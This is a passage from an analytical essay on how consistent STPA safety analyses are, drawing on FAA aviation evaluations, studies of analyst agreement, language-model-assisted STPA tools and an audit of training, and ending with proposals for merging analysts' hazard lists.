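An evaluation sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives better evidence on whether STPA's findings are right. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. Regulators had already approved these systems based on standard methods. Another team collected records of operational events, which the specialists saw only after their analysis.

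*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes the analysis of a system that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust. This is useful during an abandoned take-off, when a stuck engine could push the aircraft off the runway, but dangerous in flight. The analysts looked for causes of a shutdown in flight. The software would have to register the aircraft as on the ground and an engine as stuck. It could register an engine as stuck without any fault, because the readings "commanded thrust low" and "actual thrust high" may both be true for a moment after a pilot pulls the levers back.

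The STPA analysis identified three design flaws that could make the protection software shut down both engines. One could do so without any failure, through an interaction between three systems when a pilot moved the levers faster than usual. In 2016 and 2018, such systems did shut down both engines of aircraft in service. After the 2018 event, maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed. vanHoudt and Thomas report that the flaws behind both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

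This is unusually good evidence, because the analysts did not know about the events. But according to Thomas and Van Houdt, an analysis published in 2014 had already found these problems in an equivalent system. The organisers may therefore have known where to look, even if the analysts did not. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. The two events confirm only the findings they match.

In the final survey, every participant agreed that STPA can reveal interactions that current methods may overlook. 69% said it would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 6% said it would not, and 25% gave no answer. These opinions show that the specialists found STPA useful, but they don't show that the specialists would have reached the same results separately.

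The FAA report claims that STPA is consistent, citing later trials on the engine system from 2014 in which practitioners with standard training consistently found the system's known flaws. The report's summary of the trials does not give the number of practitioners or their rate of agreement. Finding the same serious flaws is also easier than producing the same full list, though it may matter more for safety.

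### What carries over to learned models

None of these studies had analysts assess a learned model while varying only its role, so they can't show how much of the variation between analysts comes from that choice. But they do give a reason for caution when comparing published analyses. If one person's two attempts at the same system agree only weakly to moderately, two teams' results could easily differ even if they assigned the same roles.

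A fairly simple experiment could measure how much the network's role affects the findings. Researchers could give 20 analysts a diagram with the emergency-braking network as a sensor, and another 20 a diagram that differs only in having the network as the controller. Suppose two analysts with the same diagram share half of their findings on average. The role makes little difference if two analysts with different diagrams share 45%, and a large difference if they share only 20%. A third group could draw their own diagrams, which would show how often analysts choose each role.

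Researchers would also need to separate disagreement about the diagram from disagreement about the unsafe control actions. Hulme did something similar for accident analyses by examining how each phase of a method contributed to its overall validity.

For some learned models, analysts may disagree about what counts as a loss, even before they draw the control structure. Rismani and colleagues point out that people generally agree that a crashing aircraft is unsafe, while many harms from AI are contested and depend on context. Two analysts of a video feed, for example, might disagree about whether an hour of pleasant but aimless viewing is a loss. Analysts could therefore agree less about such systems than studies of train doors and engines suggest.

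### When language models do the analysis

A language model's consistency is easier to study than a person's because the model can easily repeat an analysis many times. In the tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, the language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. The software then creates one slot for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply.

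The tool ensures that the model considers all four types of unsafe control action for every control action in the diagram, but it can't ensure that the diagram is right. Analyses using models from five vendors contained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. With four slots per control action, 45 entries require at least 12 control actions and 183 at least 46. Some of this range must reflect differences between the systems. But if two models draw the same system with different numbers of control actions, the tool will fill in both versions.

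The tool first compared analyses by matching items' identifiers, which produced 100% disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. Tetteh and colleagues replaced this method with a comparison of words. The program removes common words such as "the", then divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both. Entries match if the result is at least about 0.4.

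Even this can miss obvious matches. For example, the invented entries "The network commands braking too late while a pedestrian is crossing" and "The neural network delays the brake for a person in the road" describe the same hazard. After common words such as "the" are removed, each entry has six words left, and they share only "network". The score is one shared word out of 11 distinct words, or 0.09, so the program treats them as different hazards.

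Match rates for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints were 43 to 61 percentage points higher when Tetteh and colleagues used another language model to compare entries by meaning. They treat these higher rates as an upper bound. The matching rule can therefore affect measured agreement more than many real differences between analysts would. The same problem arises in studies of human analysts, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded risks are the same.

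Random variation in a language model's output can also mislead researchers. In an early test, Tetteh and colleagues saw a jump in how many of their governance rules the analyses covered. The jump disappeared when they repeated the test with settings that removed most of the randomness. Someone who runs a model only once can't tell which findings would appear again. The model may also make errors that look authoritative, such as citing a safety standard that doesn't apply or exist.

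Fixed settings make a language model's output repeatable, but the output can still be wrong. If the model always treats a neural network as a sensor, its analysis will always omit the unsafe commands the network can issue. Researchers could test for this default by giving several language models the same system and checking whether each one lists the network as a controller. Agreement would not show that the role is right, however, because the models may have learned the same default from similar texts.

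### Training and iteration

STPA's advocates can reply that poor results often come from people who are not really doing STPA. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years, with disappointing results. They scored the project on 70 items, each worth up to three points, based on SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA.

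| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 (not addressed) | 57 |
| 1 (partially addressed) | 10 |
| 2 (mostly addressed) | 1 |
| 3 (fully addressed) | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The engineers were talented and used STPA's terms, but they left out most of the required activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of formal training, an experienced facilitator and a review plan. They recommend two to five days of teaching, followed by a first project with a facilitator.

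The audit makes it plausible that training explains some of the variation. But Thomas and Young acknowledge that SAE published the standard only in March 2025, so the team may have done much of its work before then. Thomas and Young also have a stake in the answer, since one helped to develop STPA and the other created its security version. They did not measure whether trained teams agree.

Training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 30 analysts in the study by Hulme and Stanton were experts and still agreed only weakly to moderately, although they were not using STPA. Blaming every bad result on bad execution would also make the method impossible to criticise. To avoid this, researchers could give several trained teams the same system, check that each has followed the standard, and only then compare their results.

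A facilitator may make teams more consistent, partly by bringing the same opinions to each. If the facilitator always draws perception networks as sensors, the teams will agree, but their analyses will share the same gap. The FAA report notes that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large projects, so few people may be available to give a second opinion.

Advocates can also argue that a poor first diagram does little harm because analysts revise it as they go. In the braking example, a thorough fourth step could make up for giving the risk network the wrong role, but not for leaving out the developers. One participant in the FAA evaluation wrote that following the guidelines for building the control structure is "very important to achieve good results".

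### Reducing the dependence on one analyst

The easiest remedy is to write down the reason for each role. For example, an analyst might write that the risk network is a sensor because the braking software can decline to brake. A reviewer can then check that claim against the design, and the role has to change if the claim is false. Written reasons won't make two analysts agree, but they turn a vague disagreement into a question that an engineer can often answer. They don't help to find components that the analysts overlooked.

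Another option is for several people to analyse the system separately and merge their lists. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* found that individuals performed poorly with Net-HARMS, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analyses of both groups. The benefit depends on whether the analysts miss different things. If each finds a share p of the hazards independently, k analysts together find

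1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each analyst finds 40% of the hazards. The second column of the next table shows the result if they search independently. The third shows the result if they all use a diagram that hides 30% of the hazards and search independently for the rest.

| Analysts | Hazards found, independent analysts | Hazards found, same incomplete diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% |
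| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% |

With the shared diagram, the result cannot exceed 70%, no matter how many analysts take part. Having two analysts start from different roles may therefore be better than adding a third who uses the same diagram. One could draw the risk network as a sensor and the other as a controller, and they could then merge their lists and remove duplicates. Also diagramming the developers would take more work but would probably add more new findings.

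Merging analysts' lists also combines their mistakes, so someone has to decide which entries are real. This shouldn't be done by majority vote, because an entry that only one analyst found may be either an error or a hazard that everyone else missed. The four types of unsafe control action make entries easier to judge, because each entry must name a controller, a command and the circumstances, all of which the other analysts can check.

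Of these remedies, only checking the merged list against incident records uses evidence from outside the analysis. The check can reveal gaps in the list, but an entry with no matching incident may still describe a real hazard that has not yet caused harm. Records can also be misleading, especially when nothing has broken. If the investigation of the 2018 engine shutdown had ended with the maintenance check, the record would have contained no cause to compare with the analysis.

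New learned models have short incident records, and some of the incidents may involve versions no longer in use. Developers can partly make up for this by recording near misses, such as each time a safety driver takes over from the software. They should collect these cases before showing the analysts any of them, as the FAA project did. Otherwise the analysts may simply write loss scenarios for events they already know.
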